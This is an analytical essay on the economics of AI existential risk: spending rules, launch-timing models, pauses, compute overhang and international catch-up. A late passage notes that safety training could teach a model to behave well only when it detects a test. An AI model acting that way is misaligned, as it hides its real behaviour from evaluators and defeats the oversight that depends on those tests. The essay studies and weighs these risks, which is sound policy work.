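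There is no evidence for either elasticity. Jones calls 0.01 a plausible minimum, and 0.275 follows from setting φ and ξ at 0.5. Lashkari's (2023) slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, put two question marks over the 0.01. (The slides are dated 2023, though the paper is from 2025.) Lowering ξ from 0.5 to about 0.16 is enough to get 1.8% of GDP from the full model, and no data favour either value over the other.

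An elasticity is also hard to guess because it depends on current spending. When the budget is tiny, a 1% increase adds very little money. Under Jones's baseline, the elasticity is 0.06 when spending is 1.8% of GDP and about 0.0001 when it is $1 billion a year. So 0.01 is not a safe minimum for a world that spends very little.

### The price of a hundredth of a point

These assumptions are easier to judge as prices. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so if spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, each hundredth of a point costs $1.2 trillion on average. The price is $890 billion per hundredth of a point for the first dollars spent and rises to $2.7 trillion for the last dollars at the 15.8% optimum. Someone deciding whether to spend more needs the marginal price, which applies to the next dollar, but a successful programme's record usually shows only the average.

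Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses a hypothetical example to show one reason why marginal returns fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but whichever came second would reduce it by only a quarter of a point, because the first would already have halved the risk.

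Cutting the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 34,000 of 340 million Americans on average, which is worth $340 billion at Jones's value of $10 million per life. Even the first dollars spent in Jones's baseline buy that reduction at more than twice this amount. Spending the full 15.8% would cost $49 trillion over ten years and save 1.1 million lives on average. Those lives are worth $11 trillion at the same value, so the baseline programme costs more than it is worth.

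The rule recommends it anyway because it appears to mix two units of time. Ten years of spending go into reducing the risk, but only one year of lost consumption goes in as the cost. Solving the rule as written reproduces every row of the table above, so this isn't a quirk of the baseline. Counting all ten years means dividing the right-hand side of the rule by T, and the condition for spending nothing becomes

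ξ × WTP < 1

In the baseline, the left side is now 0.3, because a year's GDP would buy half of something worth 0.6 of a year's GDP.

With that correction, the best spending is zero in eleven of the table's twelve rows and 4.9% of GDP in the other, which includes a future generation. The rough calculation falls from 1.8% of GDP a year to 1.8% of a single year's GDP, or 0.18% a year for a decade. Elsewhere in the paper, Jones does spread the cost over time, converting the $100,000 that each person would pay to avoid a 1% risk into 5% of GDP a year for two decades. But in the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

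Under the corrected rule, spending on safety is still worthwhile, but only if the risk is higher or safety is cheaper than Jones assumes. At a baseline risk of 5%, the usual survey median, the rule gives spending of 8.3% of GDP. If φ and ξ stay at 0.5, the risk must be above about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile. Cheaper safety is the more interesting possibility, because nearly all the other published guesses put its cost far lower.

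### Guesses from people who fund the work

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures to prevent pandemics, nuclear wars and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe from about 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. To support the 0.1-point figure, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, varied to match our uncertainty, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

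They are more careful in valuing the benefits. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest official figure, and discount at 7% a year as if every benefit came at the end of the decade, which gives $646 billion. At that rate, the package would pay for itself even if it removed only 0.06 points. With less cautious inputs, including the 0.5-point cut, its benefits are more than 20 times its cost.

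The estimate gives little information about AI in particular. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for up to $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest goes to biosecurity. Shulman and Thornley do not say how much each part reduces the risk, so their cost of $40 billion per hundredth of a percentage point, or $8 billion on the more optimistic guess, is an average across three different dangers.

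Charitable funders have gone lower still. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review written some years before its publication, collects their figures. One forum answer put the amount worth paying for a hundredth of a point at $100 million to $1 billion, on a gut feeling about the grants available. An illustration by the research group Rethink Priorities has $8–20 billion buying 0.6 points, which works out at $130–330 million per hundredth. (The review converts the same figures to $1.6–4 million, which does not follow.)

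NunoSempere's own estimate assumes that AI safety researchers as a group have removed between 0.01 and 2 points of risk, and that this took 300 to 10,000 people three to seven years each. That gives a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per hundredth of a point. SoGive, the organisation that commissioned the review, doubted all the main inputs. NunoSempere adds that the AI safety community may even have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

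These prices are what it costs to reduce the risk, which is different from what the reduction is worth. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned a value of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed. That value is a threshold for judging whether a project beats ordinary charity. A funder who could buy the same reduction for $100 million would be foolish to pay $20 billion for it.

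Suppose each price is what the first hundredth of a point costs, and returns then diminish as in Jones's risk function, with a 1% risk of which half is removable. The best spending is:

| Price of the first hundredth of a point | Where it comes from | Jones's rule | Counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $890 billion | Jones, baseline | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| $40 billion | Shulman and Thornley, minimum | 2.9% | 1.4% |
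| $8 billion | Shulman and Thornley, better guess | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | Funders, top of range | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| $100 million | Funders, bottom of range | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The people most optimistic about safety work recommend small budgets because they think a small budget would remove nearly all the risk. Even the highest ξ that Jones tried, 0.99, implies a first price of about $135 billion, so every row below the baseline lies outside the range he tested.

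No experiment can settle which price is right. As NunoSempere points out, a randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the safety programme and some without. Researchers could test intermediate steps, such as whether a fellowship produces more safety research, but they would still have to guess how much risk that research removes.

### What Covid-19 and asteroids can tell us

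Jones's other benchmark is the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least that dangerous. An earlier paper by Jones and two co-authors estimated that people would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a death rate of 0.44%.

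Both figures concern what safety is worth to people, and neither measures how much spending on AI safety would reduce the risk. Lashkari objects that Covid caused identifiable deaths and had well-defined costs, while for AI the nature of the investment is unclear. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount. Giving up 4% for about a year is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up 15.8% for ten years.

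Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, with US spending on prevention at around 0.6–1.2%. That is less than Jones's baseline for AI, even though climate trends are easier to predict and climate disasters are more concrete.

Asteroids may be a closer match, since a large one could kill everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) works backwards from what the United States has spent on the threat. NASA began serious work on deflection in 2015 and changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Chevalier generously estimates the total cost at $3 billion and guesses that the effort has halved the yearly risk to Americans, from 2.4 in a million to 1.2. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000 and saves about 4,000 lives on average, at $0.75 million each.

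Jones's comparable value of life is $7.5 million. If the planner really valued lives at a tenth of that, or $750,000, the best spending on AI safety would be zero even under the rule as Jones wrote it. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

Chevalier offers explanations for the low asteroid-defence budget other than people caring less about extinction than the value of a statistical life implies. The public may struggle to judge tiny probabilities. Each government also has a reason to let another one pay, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone. Opposition hardly explains the low budget, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The halving is itself a guess, even though engineers understand asteroid defence far better than they understand how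 to make AI safe.

### Money, people and computing power

Even if a government knew the price of safety work, it could not simply buy it. One percent of US GDP would pay more than two million researchers $150,000 a year, but NunoSempere's highest figure for the AI safety community is 10,000 people. Most of the money would have to go to something other than today's experts, at least until universities and companies had trained more. The funders' prices are for small grants to people who are already available, so they are a poor guide to what the hundredth billion dollars would achieve. Jones's constant share of GDP is also flawed, because it treats a dollar spent in the first year as being as useful as one spent in the tenth.

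Computing power can absorb more spending, but it too takes time to build up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites Anthropic's report that it buys most of its computing power through multi-year commitments, well before using it. Anthropic also estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. That would be roughly $1 billion a year at the company's spending rate in the second quarter of 2026, if all computing not used for paying customers counts as research. Shulman and Thornley had put all spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, which must now be far too low.

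Gan measures safety effort as a share of computing power rather than in money. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers every later hazard. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth. Gan calculates in the earlier paper that even giving safety research all of a lab's computing power would make learning only 2.74 times as fast as at 5%.

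Gan bases the rate of learning on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, so an error in that judgment would make the rate wrong too. The project expects the chance of catastrophe to fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors have the power to cap each company's risk. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause and chooses the rate of learning that would produce the same fall. At the usual 5% share, a month of research then removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

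With these assumptions, raising safety's share from 5% to just under 15% at the expense of customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The average elasticity is 0.24, close to the 0.275 in Jones's model. The match is a coincidence, since the two figures rest on assumptions about different inputs, and it isn't evidence for either figure.

Taking the computing power from capability research instead of from customers would also delay stronger models, which mixes the effects of more safety work and more time. Gan finds that taking it from customers sacrifices less if they can use whatever computing power becomes free once the most advanced models are finished. If they can't, or if a lab already puts most of its computing power into research, some should come from capability research as well.

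Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so spending on it makes the danger arrive sooner. Gan finds that a regulator dividing a fixed budget gains more from knowing whether research has this effect than from knowing how productive it is. Not knowing the productivity in advance adds at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk in the cases Gan tests at the main budget, while not knowing whether the research speeds up capabilities adds up to 5.9 points. Productivity greatly affects how much risk remains, but it barely changes the best way to divide the budget.

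### Whether to act without the number

Lashkari doubts that safety spending and the pace of AI are separate choices, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. Jones models the two separately, but a planner who could both spend on safety and slow AI might want less of each. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, as both models assume. In the slides, Lashkari still calls the paper "admirably bold" and urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

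Chevalier goes further and says Jones's main point, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, seems incontrovertible. Her doubts are about who would pay. If rich countries fund alignment research, others can benefit from the safety without paying. If rich countries instead hold back their own AI, countries that need the income more may continue developing theirs and raise the risk again.

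Jones accepts that the effectiveness of spending is the gap in the argument. In the August 2025 slides, just before the model, he wrote "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" But he does not think this justifies waiting. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put it at 1% of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. In the slides, he argues for a third of that, about $100 billion.

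The advice to spend more holds up better than the specific amounts. At Shulman and Thornley's prices for safety work, the corrected rule still gives $150 billion to $440 billion a year, and at the funders' prices it gives $4 billion to $30 billion. By comparison, Anthropic may be devoting roughly $1 billion of computing power to safety. The advice fails if safety work is as expensive as in Jones's baseline and the risk is only 1%. Someone who accepts both assumptions should oppose a large programme, but could still support a small one to find out whether the price is really that high.

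Jones suggests taxing specialised AI chips to fund safety research. A company has little reason to spend that much voluntarily, because it bears the whole cost while nearly all the benefit goes to the rest of the world. He compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Each lab expects the others to race whatever it does and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it races too.

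## Whether delay lowers the risk

Governments and companies could also reduce the danger by delaying AI, if researchers learn how to make it safer in the meantime. But a delay postpones any gains in income and health from AI, and under some assumptions it makes a catastrophe more likely.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

In the simplest timing models, all the danger comes at the moment of launch. Let P be the probability that launching the AI kills everyone, and let safety work lower P at a rate of k a year. During the wait, people face a background hazard m of dying from something else. Someone's chance of living until a launch in year t, and then surviving it, is

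e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

A little more waiting improves the odds of surviving the launch at rate kP, but people die in the meantime, which costs m(1 − P). Waiting pays while the first is larger, so the best moment to launch is when

P = m/(k + m)

Bostrom summarises an earlier model with this logic and builds a fuller one on it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which makes m 2.5% a year. With a starting risk of 40%, the rule gives:

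| Rate at which launch risk falls (k) | Launch once the risk is | Wait | Chance of living to the launch and through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 71% or less | None | 60% |
| 5% | 33% | 3.6 years | 61% |
| 10% | 20% | 6.9 years | 67% |
| 20% | 11% | 6.4 years | 76% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 4.3 years | 86% |

Fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is fast, the risk soon becomes small. The wait is longest, at about seven years, when k is around 12%. A planner who knows only that the starting risk is 40% can therefore rule out waiting for decades, but can't tell whether to wait at all.

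That conclusion depends on counting ordinary deaths. A planner who cares only about whether humanity survives would set m to the chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1% a year and k is 10%, the planner waits 37 years, until the launch risk has fallen to 1%.

### Bostrom's timing tables

Bostrom maximises the expected length of existing people's lives instead of their chance of reaching the launch and surviving it. A successful launch raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. With safety progress of 10% a year, this change barely moves the launch point, from a risk of 19.2% to 18.6%. His other refinements matter more, as these results for a starting risk of 50% show:

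| Yearly fall in launch risk | Life-years only | Plus a 3% discount rate | Plus life twice as good after launch | Plus diminishing value of extra life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
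| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If researchers can halve the risk every year, the best wait is between three and four years in all four versions. When progress is very slow, the best choice ranges from launching today to waiting 142 years, because a 3% discount rate makes centuries of extra life worth much less. The ethical inputs therefore matter most when safety research reduces the risk very slowly.

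The planner also launches at risks that many people would find shocking. In the last version, with progress of 10% a year, the planner launches when the risk is about 21%, whether the starting risk was 50% or 99%. With progress of 50% a year, it launches at about 4%.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn much faster once they can study a working artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then to slow down as they run out of easy improvements. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. Risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months and at 25% a year for the next year, before slowing to 5% and eventually 2%. At these rates, the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives remove 48% of the remaining risk, a reduction that would take 12.6 years at the earlier rate of 5% a year.

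If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan in that scenario is to reach AGI as soon as possible and then hold it back for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his assumption about the burst of progress.

Developers could also use test results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom adds tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. In the scenario just described, but with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI already exists, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly. Tests this weak can identify extremely risky systems, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

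### How a pause could backfire

In these tables, waiting never makes the launch more dangerous, because k is never negative. But Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. Work may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Enforcing a pause may require a powerful control apparatus, which could push the future toward totalitarianism. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

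He doesn't assign probabilities to these, so they can't be used directly in the formula. Some of them would make k smaller or negative. Others, such as the permanent ban, would prevent the planner from launching at the best time. A planner who expects a badly run pause should therefore use a lower k than safety researchers' progress alone would suggest.

### Danger during the wait

Bostrom's planner can hold back a finished AGI for a year without any danger from the system itself. Gan drops that assumption. His model covers the takeoff, which lasts 18 months at full speed. At any moment the hazard is

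(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves both hazards.

The yield, the amount a month of research adds to S, determines whether delay is worthwhile. Gan has no data on the yield, so he fits it to an estimate in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a government cap on each company's risk could reduce catastrophe risk from 75% to about 40%.

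In cumulative hazard, that is a fall from 1.386 to 0.511. Gan's stand-in for the policy is a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power. If the yield is σ a month, the pause multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12σ). The existing model is still dangerous during the pause, at 0.00235 a month to begin with. The yield that fits both judgments solves

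0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The solution is σ = 0.086, which gives the 8.3% monthly reduction in later hazard. After a year, 36% of the original hazard remains. That contributes 0.493 to the total, and the danger during the pause adds 0.018.

Gan labels the 12-month pause "a modeling assumption", and it is a strong one. The AI Futures Project presents the policy as better than a plain slowdown because companies would have reasons to withdraw misaligned models, choose safer designs and pay for closer monitoring. If those measures account for part of the fall from 75% to 40%, Gan credits safety research with protection that came from elsewhere. Solving the same equation under other assumptions gives quite different yields:

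| What the policy is equivalent to | Later hazard removed per month |
|---|---|
| A 12-month pause (Gan) | 8.3% |
| A 6-month pause | 15.6% |
| A 24-month pause | 4.4% |
| A 12-month pause that explains only a fall from 75% to 60% | 3.6% |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, and all of them accept the project's 75% and 40% without question.

### Whether to pause early or late

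With the fitted yield, a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117 if the lab then follows the path it would have taken without the pause. The reduction shrinks as the takeoff continues, and from month 15.9 a pause makes catastrophe more likely. By then, another month with the current model adds too much hazard, and less future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

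The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, writing that "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion". It argues that going too fast is most dangerous at that stage, and that the AIs available then could help with safety research and governance. Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then wait rests on a similar hope.

Gan tests the argument by letting safety research become more productive as models improve, and by letting old knowledge become less useful. The pause lasts 12 months, and the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety.

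| Yield by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Catastrophe risk if the pause starts at once | If it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for better models lowers the risk noticeably only when both changes apply, and even then by just three percentage points. Losing half of the early knowledge has a much larger effect, roughly doubling the remaining risk.

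The disagreement with Bostrom comes mostly from state hazard, the risk posed by the model that already exists. At the end of Gan's full-speed path, this hazard is 0.6 a month, so pausing for one month would carry a risk of roughly 45%. Bostrom's 1.3-year wait would be reckless at that point. It makes sense only if people can study a finished AGI while keeping it safely contained, which Gan's scenario rules out.

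### Unused computing power

Gan also considers the case where nobody learns anything from safety research. If computing power stands still, a pause then adds danger because the current model stays in use for longer. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and raises the catastrophe probability from 75% to about 76%.

But computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, whether or not the lab is using it for research. After a year the lab has four times as much, which makes research twice as fast. The lab then spends less time at each dangerous capability level, which lowers state hazard by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls to 70%, even without any progress on safety. The later the pause starts, the more dangerous the model that stays in use. A pause that starts at month 12.8 or later adds more danger than the faster research afterward removes.

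A slowdown gets no such benefit. Gan proves that without safety learning, permanently limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research always raises the risk. In his scenario, the different ways of slowing down have these effects when safety research achieves nothing:

| Measure | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start, computing power keeps growing | Down 4.7 points |
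| 12-month pause at the start, computing power stands still | Up 0.7 points |
| Capability research held to 7.7% of computing power | Up 5.4 points |
| Researchers may only use AI models from 21 months earlier | Up 16.8 points |

The benefit in the first row is questionable, because many people fear that kind of sudden restart. They call the build-up of unused computing power a compute overhang. Bostrom warns that this overhang could lead to an explosive advance after the pause, in a world that has had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. The AI Futures Project, which calls unused computing power "dry tinder", worries most about international agreements, because they could last for years and leave a lot of computing power unused when they collapse.

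Gan's result holds only if each step is equally dangerous however fast the lab takes it. If a step becomes more dangerous in proportion to the lab's speed, the faster restart adds about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.201 it saves. The same early pause then raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. Gan acknowledges the problem, and no measurement shows which assumption is closer to the truth.

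### Learning first and then catching up slowly

Gan proposes that a lab devote everything to safety research for up to a year, then follow its original development timetable a year late instead of using its extra computing power to go faster. He calls this learn-then-replay. After the delay, one-eighth of the lab's computing power can do what half of it would have done a year earlier, so the lab can use the rest for safety or for customers.

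He uses it to ask whether a regulator could promise both a monthly limit on danger and a maximum delay of 12 months. In his scenario, the limit is a combined hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted yield, and reaching the limit takes 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay.

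Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted yield implies. This minimum is optimistic because it assumes all the computing power goes to safety for the entire 30 months, leaving none to build the final model. The learn-then-replay plan includes building that model, and it works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

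At 0.69, the plan cuts the probability of catastrophe to 8%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning would keep both promises, and customers would lose 4.1% of that value. The risk would also be 8%, because the plan includes only as much safety work as the limit requires.

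A regulator who insists on the danger limit has to accept a longer delay if research is less productive than expected. Gan's basic method of enforcing the limit slows development whenever the hazard reaches it. With this method, the delay is 12 months at the fitted research yield, 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

These bounds also depend on the probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan notes that they stay the same when that probability is lower, but this holds only because he lowers the danger limit in proportion. If the probability were 25% and the limit stayed at 0.049, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35.

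### What 60 to 90 days would do

The delays now being proposed are much shorter. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a speed limit to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

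The next table uses Gan's equation for a rough comparison of early pauses of various lengths. The calculations assume that safety research continues at its usual share and that computing power gives no advantage after the pause.

| Length of an early pause | Risk, starting from 75% | From 75%, with half the yield | From 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 74% | 74% | 24% |
| 2 months | 69% | 72% | 22% |
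| 3 months | 66% | 71% | 20% |
| 12 months | 40% | 57% | 10% |
| 36 months | 8% | 29% | 2% |

A three-month delay lowers a 75% risk by nine percentage points, or a 25% risk by five. These are large reductions for such a short delay, though most of the risk remains.

In the growth-risk models, a three-month delay also does very little harm. In Jones's build-or-leave model, with 10% growth from AI, the welfare loss is no larger than that from an added 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk if γ is 2, or about 0.2 points under log utility. By Bostrom's count, around 0.6% of people die during the delay. At a starting risk of 25%, a three-month delay would be justified even if it reduced risk far less than Gan's yield implies.

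If Gan's yield and Bostrom's background mortality are both right, the wait should be almost four years when the risk is 75% and 2.4 years when it is 25%. With half the yield, the waits lengthen to about six and a half years and three and a half years. These figures leave out rivals and the possibility of a botched pause.

During Amodei's waiting period, the lab can still train new models with the help of older ones, so it is not really a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are medians of wide distributions.

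The rule in Gan's paper most similar to a waiting period is the one that limits researchers to older models. It slows progress mainly late in the takeoff, when existing models are most dangerous. Gan tests the rule under ten assumptions about how safety research might work, adjusting it each time so that the total delay is one year. The rule's effect ranges from raising the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points to lowering it by 36. A waiting period could therefore do less good than an early pause that causes the same delay, and it could even do harm.

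Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland calculates that following it throughout the takeoff would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) regards 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver has to stop.

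Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown. By Gan's figures, an early pause would need to last almost four years to cut a 75% risk to 5% if safety research kept its usual share of computing power, but only 15 months if it received all of it. So part of the disagreement is about how people would use the extra time.

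### How much time rivals allow

The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan's 12-month limit comes from that estimate and is much shorter than the combined rule's recommended waits of several years.

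*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a follower catches up with the leader in AI. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, and this help runs out as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The 12-month estimate therefore depends on the follower remaining short of computing power.

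A country can also lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe while raising the global risk. In Gan's example, a monthly danger limit and a ban on using the newest models for research both lower the leader's chance. But they also slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and has very capable but less safe systems, so the global risk rises.

The project still favours the United States slowing down alone if necessary, partly because China might then slow down too. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China could get the most dangerous systems almost immediately. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security might even lengthen the American lead.

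A delay of several years would probably require an agreement between the two countries, and growing computing power makes such an agreement harder to keep. A country that secretly resumed work after two years could advance much faster than one that cheated on the first day. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to under six months after two years. The agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, when deterring cheating would cost more than at least one side would pay. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

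### How researchers could measure the yield

Most of these results depend on the productivity of safety work, meaning how quickly it reduces danger. Gan argues that even a rough measurement of productivity would be valuable, because a regulator only needs to rule out low values. Evidence that productivity is at least the fitted value, rather than at least 0.69 times that value, would cut the cost to customers from 13% to 4.1%.

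The assessors that the AI Futures Project wants to place inside companies could collect some of this evidence. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, already publishes risk reports based on access to several companies, but the project notes that the reports contain no numerical estimates of risk. To measure the yield, assessors would have to estimate the risk repeatedly and separate the effect of safety research from the effect of more capable models.

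They could start by counting how often a model behaves dangerously in tests. Suppose it does so in 100 of 10,000 runs, and safety researchers then work on it for a year without making it more capable. At Gan's fitted yield, the count should fall to about 92 after one month, a change that could easily be chance, and to about 36 after a year. If research were only 0.57 times as productive, the count after a year would be about 55. Researchers could just about distinguish these two rates after a year, but not after a 90-day wait.

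The count would be a good guide only if catastrophes became rarer in step with bad behaviour in tests. But safety training might teach a model to behave well when it detects a test, which would make the measured yield too high. Researchers would also need to check whether methods developed on one model still work on its successors. If half the knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff, learn-then-replay does not deliver both of Gan's promises even at the fitted yield.

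## What happens without frontier AI

The value of a delay also depends on what people would live through while the AI is on hold. Every growth-risk model includes assumptions about this, though often only as a few parameter values. Jones assumes 2% growth, 1% mortality and no extinction risk in a world without AI. Bostrom assumes that people keep dying at ordinary rates until the AI is launched. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing technology is dangerous, and in their model a permanent halt to progress makes catastrophe certain.

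### Why stopping is not safe

In the simplest version of that model, from the December 2024 draft, all the danger is state hazard, so if technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays where it is. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation*, on For Our Posterity, that "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk". A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over a century, 63% over a thousand years and nearly 100% over ten thousand. Going back to a safer time would not help for long either, because people returned to the world of 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

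Humanity can last indefinitely only if the hazard falls toward zero fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. In that case, faster progress lowers the cumulative hazard by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level. Otherwise, catastrophe comes eventually, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change that.

Surviving forever is a demanding standard, and people alive today have less at stake in it. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, 51 years of stagnation would carry the same total risk as taking a 5% risk once.

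### How wealth can lower the hazard

Faster progress brings protective inventions sooner. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, it also makes people rich enough to want more safety. To model this, they let a planner give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which sets the maximum people could consume, x is the share of that maximum they consume, and δ̄ is a constant. More technology raises the hazard, and a lower x reduces it. In the model, β must be larger than α, so the hazard would fall if people held consumption steady and spent all further gains on safety.

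At first people are poor and extra consumption is valuable, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later people have more to lose and value an extra dollar less, so the planner starts to give up consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once the country is rich.

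γ, the curvature of utility, must be above 1 for the hazard to fall fast enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. In that case, the value of the future levels off as people get richer, and the hazard the planner tolerates shrinks in proportion to c^(1−γ), where c is consumption. With γ at 2, the tolerated hazard halves each time consumption doubles. Under log utility, where γ is 1, the hazard falls too slowly, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

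In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows 2% a year and the hazard today is 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years before falling, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is 65%. Their formulas imply that in the long run the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so halving it takes about 170 years, and that consumption grows only 0.8% a year because safety takes up so much of what people could consume.

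Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the simulation's 65% chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A planner who cared only about survival would therefore refuse the leap if it carried more than a 1.1% risk of catastrophe. The same planner would accept a risk of up to 35% from an AI that ended all other dangers at once. Both risk limits are rough, partly because the simulated hazard covers every human technology, including any danger from AI.

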